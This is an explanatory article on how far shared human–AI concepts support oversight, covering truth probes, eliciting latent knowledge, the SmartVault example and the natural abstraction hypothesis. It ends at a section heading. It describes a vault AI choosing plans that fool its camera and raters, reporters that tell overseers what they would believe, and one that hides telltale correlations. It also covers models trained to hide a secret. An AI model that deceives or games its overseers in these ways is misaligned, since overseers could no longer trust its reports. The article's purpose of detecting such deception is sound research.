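# How far concepts shared by humans and AI models would help oversight and ontology identification

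## What it means for a person and a model to share a concept

Large language models and other neural networks store what they have learned about the world as numbers, while the people who oversee them use concepts to judge whether a statement is false, a request is harmful, or a diamond is in a vault. Several methods of overseeing a model, or of aligning it (making it behave as people want), rely on connecting the numbers to the concepts. An overseer might ask the model about what it has learned, look inside it for signs of falsehood, shift its internal state toward a concept such as honesty, give it a goal in everyday words, or translate its internal state into text. These methods all assume that something in the model corresponds to the human concept, but they don't all need the same kind of correspondence.

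### Activations, latent variables and ontologies

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that holds the network's state at one layer and one position in the text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the layers as reading from and writing to a common stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so information can persist and build up. The activation at the full stop that ends "The city of Paris is in Australia" can therefore carry information about the whole sentence.

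That sentence is false. The concept "this statement is false" is a good example because overseers want it and researchers have studied it heavily. Falsehood is a latent variable, meaning a quantity in a model of the world that one infers rather than observes directly. Temperature and "a theft occurred" are also latent variables. A reader can see the words of the sentence but has to use what they know about Paris to work out that it is false.

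An ontology is the set of concepts or variables in which a person or a model represents the world. The human ontology includes cities, countries and falsehood. Which concepts a model's ontology includes is an empirical question, and some of them may have no names. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they explicitly allow concepts with no natural human description. They also note that most research has studied concepts people readily understand, so the published evidence is skewed toward concepts researchers thought to look for.

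### A concept as a direction

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept is a direction in that space, and the more strongly the concept is present, the further the point lies along that direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with different cats, whose points cluster because they all lie far along the directions for "furriness" and "pointy-earedness".

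To find such a direction for truth and falsehood, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, took 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They recorded the activation at each final full stop and trained a probe, a small classifier, on 1,116 of the statements. The probe computes

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

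where $h$ is the activation, $\mu$ is the average activation over the training statements, $w$ is a list of 4,096 weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ until true statements score high and false ones low. The finished $w$ is the truth direction, and falsehood is the same line followed the other way.

Models do not represent every concept as a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are), and lists counterexamples to the strong version. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, the days of the week lie on a circle. Failing to find a direction for a concept therefore does not prove that the model lacks the concept.

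### Recovery, use and boundary

Suppose someone claims that a model has the concept "false". There are at least three ways to test the claim.

- **Recovery:** an observer can read the concept off the activations.
- **Use:** changing the concept in the activations changes the model's behaviour in the way one would expect.
- **Boundary:** the model's version of the concept agrees with the human one in unusual cases as well as ordinary ones.

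The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose a similar list of criteria for belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Probes can recover the concept of falsehood well, at least for simple facts. The probes of Poulis and colleagues separated true from false city statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether some earlier truth probes relied on wording by training a classifier on the words alone. The training statements were about cities, and the test statements were negated claims about Spanish–English translation. The words-only classifier scored 0.50, which is chance, while the published probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. The activations evidently contain information beyond the wording.

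A model may not use the direction from which a probe reads a concept. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this with birth years in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They fitted a linear probe to read a person's birth year from Llama-2-7B's activation at the person's name. Then they took a person born in the 1920s, for example, replaced the part of the activation along the probe's direction with the same part from a person born in the 1980s, and looked at how the model completed "was born in 19". If the model used that direction, the predicted decade should have moved toward the 1980s. With an ordinary least-squares probe, it hardly moved, and the mean squared error against the new decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Yet of the directions they compared, this one gave the most accurate readings of birth year, with an error of 0.067 on a scale where always guessing the average would give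 1. A probe with a penalty on large weights read birth years less accurately (0.25), but swapping along its direction reduced the error against the new decade to 7.1. Swapping along a direction trained purely for its effect on the output reduced it to 6.4.

The reason is a piece of old statistics. Along each main axis of variation in the activations, the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

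where cov measures how the activations along that axis vary together with birth year, $\sigma^2$ is how much they vary at all, $\lambda$ is the penalty and $n$ the number of examples. Without a penalty, an axis along which the activations barely move has a tiny denominator, and a faint correlation there earns an enormous weight. Such axes help the probe to read and do nothing in the model. The penalty puts a floor under the denominator. Note where the fault lies in this case: Llama-2-7B does have a usable direction for birth year, and the first probe missed it. When one direction fails the use test, the concept may still be at work along another.

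Truth probes show a milder form of the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively. They split its activations into 16,384 learned features and ranked them by alignment with a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to each. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that were in both top 100s flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing equally many features that ranked high only for probe alignment flipped 6 percent, and removing equally many random features flipped 1 percent.

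A model can also use information that a probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) looked at image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the image patches that contained objects influenced the model's count, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count well from these patches, but they no longer influenced the model's count.

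"In the way one would expect" is a separate requirement. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction extracted from contrasting examples can also carry other factors that happened to occur together in those examples. Pushing on "false" might then also push on, say, rudeness. The behaviour would change, but that would not be evidence that the direction represents falsehood.

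Negated sentences are unusual enough to serve as a boundary test. Poulis and colleagues applied the probe they had trained on plain city statements to negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They scored it by AUROC, which is 1 when a probe ranks every true statement above every false one, 0.5 for guessing and 0 when the order is exactly backwards. In layers 4 to 10 the probe scored about 0 on negated sentences, though it was near perfect on affirmative ones. They attribute this to early layers mixing up truth with whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. The same pattern would appear if the probe's direction tracked whether the city and country belong together rather than whether the statement is true. The problem is gone by the middle layers, so even within a single model the concept's boundary depends on which layer is probed.

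The disagreement returns with harder statements. The same probe did poorly on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on one-step sums did worse on two-step sums and worse still on three-step ones. To a person, a wrong total is false in the same sense as a wrong country. These small models may not have worked out the answers to the longer sums, in which case no concept of falsehood would help. That cannot fully explain the counting result, because a probe trained on the five-city statements themselves reached 0.82, while one trained on a two-city version got 0.57 on them. The models therefore represented some of the information, but along a different direction from the one the two-city probe used.

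Sometimes people have not settled a concept's boundary either. The article *ontology identification*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical agent that values diamonds and defines them by their carbon atoms. Once the agent learns about neutrons, it must decide whether carbon-14 counts. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. In such cases, a model has no human answer to match until people decide on one.

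### An invented model that passes only the recovery test

A hypothetical help-desk model accepts or rejects statements, and its activation has just two numbers. The first, $u$, is high when a statement's words rarely occur together in the training text. The second, $s$, is 1 if the speaker is a staff member and 0 otherwise. The model accepts a statement if $s$ is 1 and rejects it otherwise, whatever the value of $u$.

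The model's overseers collect a thousand plain statements. The value of $u$ is near 0.9 for most false statements, such as "Paris is in Australia", and near 0.1 for most true ones. A probe that labels a statement false when $u$ is above 0.5 is right 98 percent of the time, so the concept passes the recovery test.

Next they take a true statement from a staff member and raise $u$ from 0.1 to 0.9. If $u$ were the concept of falsehood the model uses, the model should now reject the statement. It still accepts it, because acceptance depends only on $s$.

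Finally, the overseers try odd cases. "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is false, but people often repeat it, so $u$ is low and the probe classifies it as true. "There is a hamlet in Scotland called Moscow" is true, but hardly anyone writes it, so the probe flags it. The overseers have built a detector of rare phrases, which seemed to detect falsehood only because rarity and falsehood were correlated in their thousand statements.

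### Relations between concepts

Two ontologies can contain the same concepts and arrange them differently. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) measures this by comparing a model's behaviour with a graph of human concepts that runs from specific to general. The method assumes that if a model tends to confuse two things, it represents them as similar. For each input, the method assigns the model's probability for each possible answer to the matching concept in the graph, then sums these to get the probabilities of more general concepts. The probability of "flower", for example, is the sum of the probabilities for poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower.

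Boggust and colleagues' main example is an image classifier that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, which the human graph gathers into 20 groups of five. They show three photographs on which the model divided its probability about 60/20/20 among three classes. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty ($-\sum v \log_2 v$ over the probabilities $v$), is roughly 1.4 bits for each. For one photograph, the three classes were all trees, so the model was unsure only of the species, and moving up to the group "trees" reduces the uncertainty to zero. For another, the classes included elephant and mushroom, perhaps because both are grey. Those three classes belong to three unrelated groups, so moving up a level doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

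This drop in entropy from one level to the next is what they call abstraction match. For images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, 74 percent of the uncertainty disappeared at the level of "people", so the classifier seems to have that grouping. Most of its mistakes were more serious, and in about half of them it spread its probability over at least four separate concepts.

For the third photograph, the model's output was split between shark, whale and dolphin. The human graph puts sharks with the fish and the other two with aquatic mammals, so this counts as a partial mismatch. But it is reasonable for a model trained only on tiny pictures to group large grey sea animals together, and for some purposes a person would do the same. A mismatch in relations shows that two arrangements differ, but not which one suits the task. The method is also limited because it uses outputs as a stand-in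 for what is inside the model, and it has little to measure when the model is confident and right.

### From full overlap to alien representation

Ontology identification is the task of finding the correspondence between a model's internal variables and the concepts people use. The term is central to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The report treats each human concept as a function of the model's variables. In its example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, a person tracks one variable, the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "out of the country". The model might instead have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. No single variable would mean "the diamond is in the vault", but the translation is still short, since it only requires finding the diamond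 among the points and checking which region it is in.

A real example is a network trained on move records of Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes for "black" and "white" were only 62 to 75 percent accurate, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 percent. The network represents discs as belonging either to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the two schemes. If the researchers had probed only for their own categories, they might have concluded that the network had no clear representation of the board.

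Cases like these range from full overlap to alien representation. In full overlap, every human concept an overseer cares about has a short and reliable translation into the model's variables. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, a conjecture that different learners of the same world settle on much the same concepts, models would be closer to this end. In alien representation, human concepts have no short or reliable translation. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model could represent atoms where people think in solid objects, or predict society using principles about how ideas spread that never refer to individual people. They worried most about "messy" mismatches, in which the model contains nothing that a person would recognise as an abstraction.

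Partial overlap falls in between, with the model sharing some human concepts and not others. The degree of overlap is hard to express as a single number because it can vary with the concept, the layer and the test. In the middle layers of the Llama model above, probes found a clean direction for falsehood about cities, but they found none for falsehood about three-step sums.

The five methods of oversight and alignment call on the three tests in different ways:

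| Method | Recovery | Use | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a model what it knows | Needed | Needed: the answer should rest on the same variables as the model's own predictions | Needed, above all where people cannot check the answer |
| Probing for falsehood and harm | Needed | Not strictly: a sign the model ignores can still give warning while the correlation holds | Needed on every kind of input the probe monitors |
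| Steering along a concept | Needs a direction, though not an accurate reading | Needed | Needed on the inputs where the overseer steers |
| Giving goals in human terms | Needed | Needed: the goal has to drive the choice of actions | Needed most, since a strong search for high scores can land on odd cases |
| Translating internal states into text | Needed for each concept in the text | Needed if the text is to explain conduct | Needed for the words to mean what a reader takes them to mean |

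## Asking a model what it knows

Developers train language models' answers on human judgements, and people can only judge what they can see. This limits asking, which otherwise looks like the easiest of the five methods because language models already answer questions in ordinary words. Christiano and colleagues wrote their 2021 report about the cases where this limit matters most, in which a model has learned something about the world that its overseers cannot notice. They named the problem of getting the model to report it "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

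### The SmartVault and its reporter

In their running example, the vault with the diamond is a building called the SmartVault, and an AI operates its many sensors and actuators. The AI is built around a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera would record next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the highest rating.

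Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so the raters have to rely on the video. Suppose that in one sequence a thief takes the diamond and the camera keeps showing a picture of it. The raters would give that sequence a top rating, and if it is easier than stopping the thief, the search may well select it. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the search could find ways around them.

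The predictor, however, has to get the video right, and it can't predict that the camera will show a diamond after the theft unless something in its internal state reflects the tampering. The proposal is to attach a reporter, an extra output that shares this internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truthful "no" would be enough reason to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the trick worked.

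People can train the reporter only on scenes they understand, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They have to hope that it keeps answering honestly in scenes they don't understand. There is some reason to hope so, because the predictor already represents what is happening, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to put that into words.

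### Two reporters with the same score

To find out how this could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. Given some observations, one can use the net to calculate how likely each variable's values are. The predictor's net and the human's net contain different variables. Real neural networks are messier, but they wanted a training method that works however the model thinks, so a method that fails in this simple case does not meet their goal.

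Write $z$ for the values the predictor has inferred for its variables, $v$ for its predicted video and $a$ for the actions. There are then two ways of answering a question $q$:

$$\text{direct translator: } A(q,\,T(z)) \qquad\qquad \text{human simulator: } A(q,\,H(v,a))$$

$T$ converts the predictor's variables into human ones. $H$ is the inference a person would make from the video and the actions. $A$ computes the answer from the human variables. So the direct translator reports whether the diamond is in the vault, and the human simulator reports whether a person watching the video would think it is there.

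In the training scenes people can tell what happened, so $T(z)$ and $H(v,a)$ match and the two reporters get the same score. Their answers differ when a plan fools the camera, which is when the overseers need the answer. If the people labelling the scenes make any mistakes, the human simulator copies them and scores better. If they make none, the outcome depends on which reporter gradient descent happens to produce (gradient descent trains a network by adjusting its numbers in small steps to reduce error).

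Christiano and colleagues count a failure only when the question is clear, the answer is wrong and the model evidently had the information. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it is clearly theft, but it's unclear whether replacing its atoms one at a time over many years is, and they don't ask the reporter to decide. This makes the boundary requirement milder than it might seem, because the model's "diamond in the vault" has to match the human concept only in clear cases, though these include some that no human could recognise from the video.

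Some human concepts fit the world too poorly to have many clear cases. If overseers believed that flu came from miasma, or bad air, they might ask whether there was miasma at a party where ten people fell ill. The researchers would like the reporter to answer "yes" if the illnesses had the usual cause of such clusters and "no" if somebody had poisoned the guests. But they wouldn't count a wrong answer as a failure of the reporter, because "miasma" is too poor a concept to determine exactly what the right answer would be.

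### Why better labels don't help

An obvious remedy is to find scenes where observers misjudge what happened but somebody knows the truth. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing happened. Training now penalizes a reporter that imitates this observer, because its answer contradicts the operator's label.

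Training doesn't penalize a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, one who checks all hundred weaknesses, but that reporter still isn't honest. If the AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting an effect in transistors that nobody knows about, even the most thorough human observer would miss it. No operator could have planned such an attack, so the training scenes contain no deliberate example of it.

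People could try to learn about transistors first, with AI assistants to speed up the science. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, but object that this approach could take too much compute. Gradient descent gave the predictor its knowledge by fitting data, and there's no reason why explaining that knowledge to people should take as little compute. A model that explains why a protein folds as it does might well need far more compute to train than one that just predicts the fold. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds little to the compute needed to train the unaligned model, and within that budget the predictor may know things that people and their assistants have not yet learned.

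Imitative generalization was meant to close this gap by using gradient descent to do the learning for people. An algorithm searches over possible changes to the human's model of the world. For each change, a learned function estimates what people would predict if they adopted it. The algorithm keeps the change that yields the best predictions, with a penalty for changes people find improbable. People then use the improved model to operate the vault and label scenes. If this works, they understand the transistors while still knowing what a diamond is.

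Ontology mismatch defeats this approach. The model that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", or it may still have the variable but with a different meaning, which is worse if nobody notices. People could then use the model to predict video very well, but not to label anything except the video. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. After a few years, people might find the parts of the code that correspond to everyday objects, and the right match might be obvious once they saw it. But nobody could say how to recognise the right match in general, and a naive search for one can turn up the human simulator again.

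Imitative generalization therefore needs the best predictive model to use the concepts in the overseers' questions, so that people can adopt the model and still answer those questions. The model can use any concepts, however strange, for other things, such as transistors.

### Three kinds of mismatch

The atoms-and-solid-objects case from the previous section is a lower-level mismatch, in which the model has finer variables than people do. It is the standard illustration, though Christiano and colleagues thought it unlikely to arise in practice. If it did, they expected ordinary science to handle it unusually well, because people could track how the small things make up the large ones. $T$ would be systematic, though possibly long.

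The model that predicts society without referring to individuals is a case of higher-level mismatch. It would still be good at predicting what individuals say, so the reporter could easily produce the human answers. This is a problem because an honest answer needs a variable the model may never have computed, and $T$ would have to work it out from scratch.

The "messy" mismatches they worried about most are harder to picture. They suggested that a model might use rules of thumb for thinking that are mixed up with beliefs about the world, or a mass of correlations that captures real regularities without any hierarchy of parts and wholes. Nobody knows what $T$ would look like in these cases or how long it would be, and they offered no example from a real model. Their evidence in 2021 was that people who looked inside language models recognised some computations but failed to recognise many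 others. They considered it quite possible that the models used mostly human concepts.

### Making the human simulator expensive

If the labels can't distinguish the two reporters, training could still favour one of them through a penalty added to the score. Both reporters answer the training questions equally well, so training would select the one with the lower penalty. How much the overlap between human and AI concepts helps depends on which penalty is used.

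**Complexity.** The human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world and a way to reason with it ($H$). The direct translator needs only definitions of human concepts in the predictor's variables ($T$). A penalty on length therefore favours the direct translator whenever $T$ is shorter than $H$. $T$ gets longer as the two ontologies grow further apart, while the length of $H$ depends only on the human. A short loop can find the diamond among the predictor's points in space. Counting the people in a room from the values of physical fields also requires definitions of atoms, molecules and bodies, and with enough such layers $T$ becomes longer than $H$.

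Christiano and colleagues work through an example of this in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. The humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain these numbers with objects, such as a thing of size 5 that moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The human simulator has to store only how the objects behave, so its length grows more slowly. The direct translator is short for a five-cell object, but it could be longer than the human simulator for an enormous one.

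Overseers could make this penalty favor the direct translator more by training a separate reporter for a single question. The direct translator then needs only one definition, while the human simulator still needs much of the human model. Even a partial overlap in concepts would then be useful, because a short translation for "diamond" helps even if "robber" has none.

**Computation time.** The human simulator has to reason from the video to a belief. The direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred, which takes almost no time if the concept has its own variable. But in a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables, answering nearly any question might require consulting a great many of them, while the human simulator's reasoning might be easy in the scenes used for training. Harder scenes help only if they are hard for the human simulator alone. An encrypted message, for example,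 would defeat both reporters. The three researchers could not rule out that someone might design a suitable set of scenes, and they considered a penalty on computation time more promising than one on complexity.

**Downstream variables.** The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. So one can penalize the reporter for all the computation that went into the variables it reads. Suppose a thief steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips an hour later. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft, while the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed the rip.

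The counterexample here is a hybrid reporter, which answers "the diamond is safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. For example, a careful thief might first rig the camera so that it always shows the diamond, then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft may still happen, so the hybrid reports that it is safe. A short translation makes the diamond's location easier to read, but it does not remove this shortcut, which exists because what people will believe is settled before the diamond's fate is. Overlap therefore helps less with this penalty than with the other two.

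Christiano and colleagues tried two further penalties, one of them on reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator works with only one predictor, whereas a human simulator works with any predictor that outputs video. But a human simulator can avoid the penalty by spot-checking a few of the predictor's variables and outputting nonsense if they look unfamiliar, because it then works with only one predictor too. Memorising what to check is easy if the predictor is simple to describe, as a simulation of physics might be, even if it has many variables.

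The other penalty looks for inconsistency across scenes. Suppose the AI's actions repeatedly access one location in memory, which is a step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor accounts for this and assigns tampering a 49 percent chance and a successful defence of the diamond 1 percent, so the diamond looks safe in about half of the predicted videos. A person sees nothing special in the memory access and thinks tampering and a successful defence equally unlikely, at 1 percent each. The human simulator therefore attributes half of the safe-looking diamonds to each cause. It reports tampering in about 25 percent of cases and a successful defence in another 25 percent, but hardly ever both, since either is enough to explain the picture. Independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6 percent of the time, so the penalty can detect the human simulator by this negative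 correlation. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 percent of cases, a successful defence in 1 percent and both together in 0.5 percent, which is what independence predicts.

However, a more capable reporter can look for such correlations and adjust its answers to hide them. This requires a rough estimate of where human beliefs are wrong, and a model slightly better than the human one may be enough to produce it. If the predictor is vastly larger than both of these models, this kind of cheating could take less computation than translating.

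Every penalty had a counterexample, and most of the counterexamples involved a very large or unfamiliar predictor. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful than this might suggest, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent. If they had to use a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as suspect if any one of them reported tampering. A reporter that goes wrong on unfamiliar scenes most likely gives the answer a human would give, so a single report of tampering should be taken seriously even if the other reporters disagree. Only one of the reporters would then have to find the translation.

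They were also very unsure how much of ELK's remaining difficulty comes from ontology identification, and thought it might be 50 percent or 5 percent. They thought much of the rest comes from models that learn or run searches while making a prediction, because the knowledge can then be inside another model that the first one has built. If the lower figure is right, even a perfect match between human and model concepts would leave most of the difficulty unresolved.

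### "A tree" and "what people call a tree"

The hope that a model will learn the direct translator $T$ by default is strongest when the overlap is complete, because $T$ is then little more than a pointer to the right variable. But a model that predicts people's words and actions can also use a variable that records what people believe, which makes $H$ a pointer too.

The forum post *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* uses trees as an example. People have some procedure for deciding whether a thing is a tree, and a good enough fake passes it. To predict how people will behave around the fake, a model should represent that procedure, including its mistakes. Knowing whether the fake is really a tree is more useful for predicting what will happen to it in a storm. Both concepts are natural for a model to have, and they agree in ordinary cases, so a probe or a reporter trained on those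 cases could find either.

The post is more pessimistic than this about whether a model would represent the concept "really a tree". It defines the concept as whatever people would settle on after all the study they'd approve of. It says that such study is unlikely to settle on an answer in every case, and that there is little reason for a model trained on internet text to represent the result. One reader replied that a model which learns from human feedback while acting in the world would have to connect human words to real things. The answer was that a person who asks for a tree to be cut down can also be fooled, for instance by a papier-mâché replacement, and the feedback would then reward the deception.

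Understanding the question isn't enough either. The post imagines a person in a room with a computer that simulates the world molecule by molecule. The person knows what "is there really a tree?" means, but still has to work out the answer from the molecules. In the post's optimistic case, some abstractions are universal enough to make this easy. Its author expected the opposite as models became more capable, based on intuition rather than measurements.

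*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* credits the researcher Collin Burns with an argument that the honest reporter must still have a short description. The correct answers to a list of questions that no human can answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis (then unproved) is true, would distinguish the reporter that tells the truth from the one that repeats human opinion. The list need not be long, so little information separates the two reporters. But the argument doesn't give anyone the answers, and gradient descent might still struggle to find a network that has a short description.

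Shared concepts still improve the odds of training an honest reporter when it and the human simulator are equally simple pointers. Labelling errors favour the human simulator, and the tolerable error rate depends on how many examples the honest reporter needs. If it needs 10,000, Christiano and colleagues reckon that an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. A short translation should take fewer examples to learn, so it should tolerate a higher error rate. And if "there is a diamond" and "people think there is a diamond" are single variables, researchers might be able to tell them apart by how each connects to the rest of the network. Christiano and colleagues think the hard cases are those where a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals, because a reporter can then more or less create the structure that researchers are looking for.

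### Experiments with untruthful models

Researchers have since trained models to say one thing and represent another, and then tried to recover what the models represent. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight language models and 12 sets of two-choice questions. Each model answers correctly when the name Alice is in the prompt and makes a systematic mistake when the name is Bob. In the addition questions, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

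The reporters in this experiment were linear probes. The researchers trained them on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob. They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score of a probe trained to follow Bob's mistakes, 0.53 on average, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, 0.87. The best method recovered 75 percent of the gap between them, and 89 percent when the test questions were no harder than the training ones.

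This is evidence for the hopeful view. In Alice's contexts, the correct answer is the same as what the model is about to output, so a probe trained only on these contexts could learn to find either. The probes mostly found the correct answer in the middle layers, but which one they found became less predictable in later layers.

A method that relied on consistency did much worse. It searches for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, and uses labels only to decide which end means "true". When Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's and Bob's contexts together, it recovered 15 percent of the gap. One likely reason is that Bob's answers are as consistent under negation as Alice's.

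However, these results provide little evidence about ontology mismatch. The researchers had trained the models to give the human-approved answer whenever Alice was in the prompt, which encouraged the models to represent that answer. The probes only had to find a human concept that was already there. A real test would use questions that human experts can't answer. Mallen and colleagues explain that they didn't attempt one because nobody would know whether the probe was right.

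Later experiments hid specific facts in models. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. Both clever questioning and methods that read the model's activations recovered it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), by the same lead authors, introduced a harder test. One of its models behaves as if the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The most effective techniques in every setting used prefilling, in which an auditor writes the opening of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

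In this model, the concept "female" passes the recovery and use tests from the previous section, but the model still answers a plain question falsely, so overlap does not make a model honest. Overlap may have made the secret easier to extract, though, since the model already had the words for it and only had to finish a sentence. Prefilling would help less with a fact that the model represents in a form no sentence can express.

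*MechELK* (2026) combines several of these ideas. It locates the activations that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, intervenes on them to check that the link is more than a chance correlation, and then shifts them to bring the knowledge out. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3 percent of the cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. The intervention check matters because probes often read from directions that the model doesn't use. But scoring such a test requires knowing the right answers, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work where overseers don't know them.

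Two other projects use different reporters. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to disclose what the model knows, partly because earlier work found that models explain their own computations better than other models can. If people train that persona on cases they can check, the same problem arises as with the SmartVault's reporter. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes plans for a separate assistant model that would learn from many experiments on the model under study. If overseers asked whether the model under study has an objective it wouldn't disclose, the assistant would turn the question into a testable criterion and produce data that meet it. Overseers could then check the evidence instead of trusting a translation, at least for questions about the model's behaviour. It is less clear what experiment on the model would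 show whether the diamond is in the vault, because that is a question about the world.

### From reporters to explanations

The Alignment Research Center no longer works mainly on reporters. The change grew out of an idea in the 2021 report. Both reporters can give consistent answers, but for different reasons. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's variables are, while the human simulator's are consistent because it has searched for a story that fits. Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about using these reasons to tell the reporters apart, though they could not define what a reason was.

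*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, reports that nobody has yet turned this hope into a precise conjecture. The project closest to it, which would flag an output that looks good for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold. The centre now tries to estimate how a network behaves from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones, so a reporter's truthfulness in every training scene would not by itself be a reason to trust it. For one simple kind of network with random weights, the researchers can already estimate the average output more efficiently than by running the network on samples. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and the researchers plan to detect that structure as it forms during training.

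In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, again the centre's executive director, describes two bets behind this plan. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding such explanations for neural networks is at most a little harder than training them. An explanation of why a model answers correctly in training could show in advance when it will stop doing so, for example if it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He gives the centre about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

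This route doesn't need a reporter or shared concepts to predict what a network will output, but it does need a mathematical function that scores those outputs, or the states of the world they lead to, as good or bad. The Alignment Research Center describes this as the most neglected part of the agenda. A function that scores states of the world has to identify the people and the diamonds in them, so it faces the translation problem again.

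## When a human concept is guaranteed to have a translation

An honest reporter needs a function $T$ that translates the predictor's variables into human ones, but Christiano and colleagues had no general way to tell whether such a function exists for a given concept. John Wentworth and David Lorell have since proved that it must exist under a certain condition. That condition comes from Wentworth's older and much broader conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis.

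### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth divided the conjecture into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a small summary holds all the information that matters far away from the system. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation. Human compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds and machines learn approximately the same summaries.

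Much of the case for abstractability rests on chaos. When balls bounce around a box without losing energy, their number, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. Small uncertainties about each ball's position and speed keep growing until those details can't help predict anything. This makes convergence look plausible, because any system that has to predict the gearbox would do well to track the angle. The forum post *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes convergence, in line with an earlier objection that natural abstractions depend on the observer.

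Wentworth considered the first two claims empirical and the third partly mathematical. Abstractability and convergence could also hold without human compatibility, in which case AI models would share concepts with one another but people would use different ones.

Translation requires less than convergence, because a human concept can be translated even if the model has no variable for it, as long as the model's other variables determine the concept's value.

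### Mediation and redundancy

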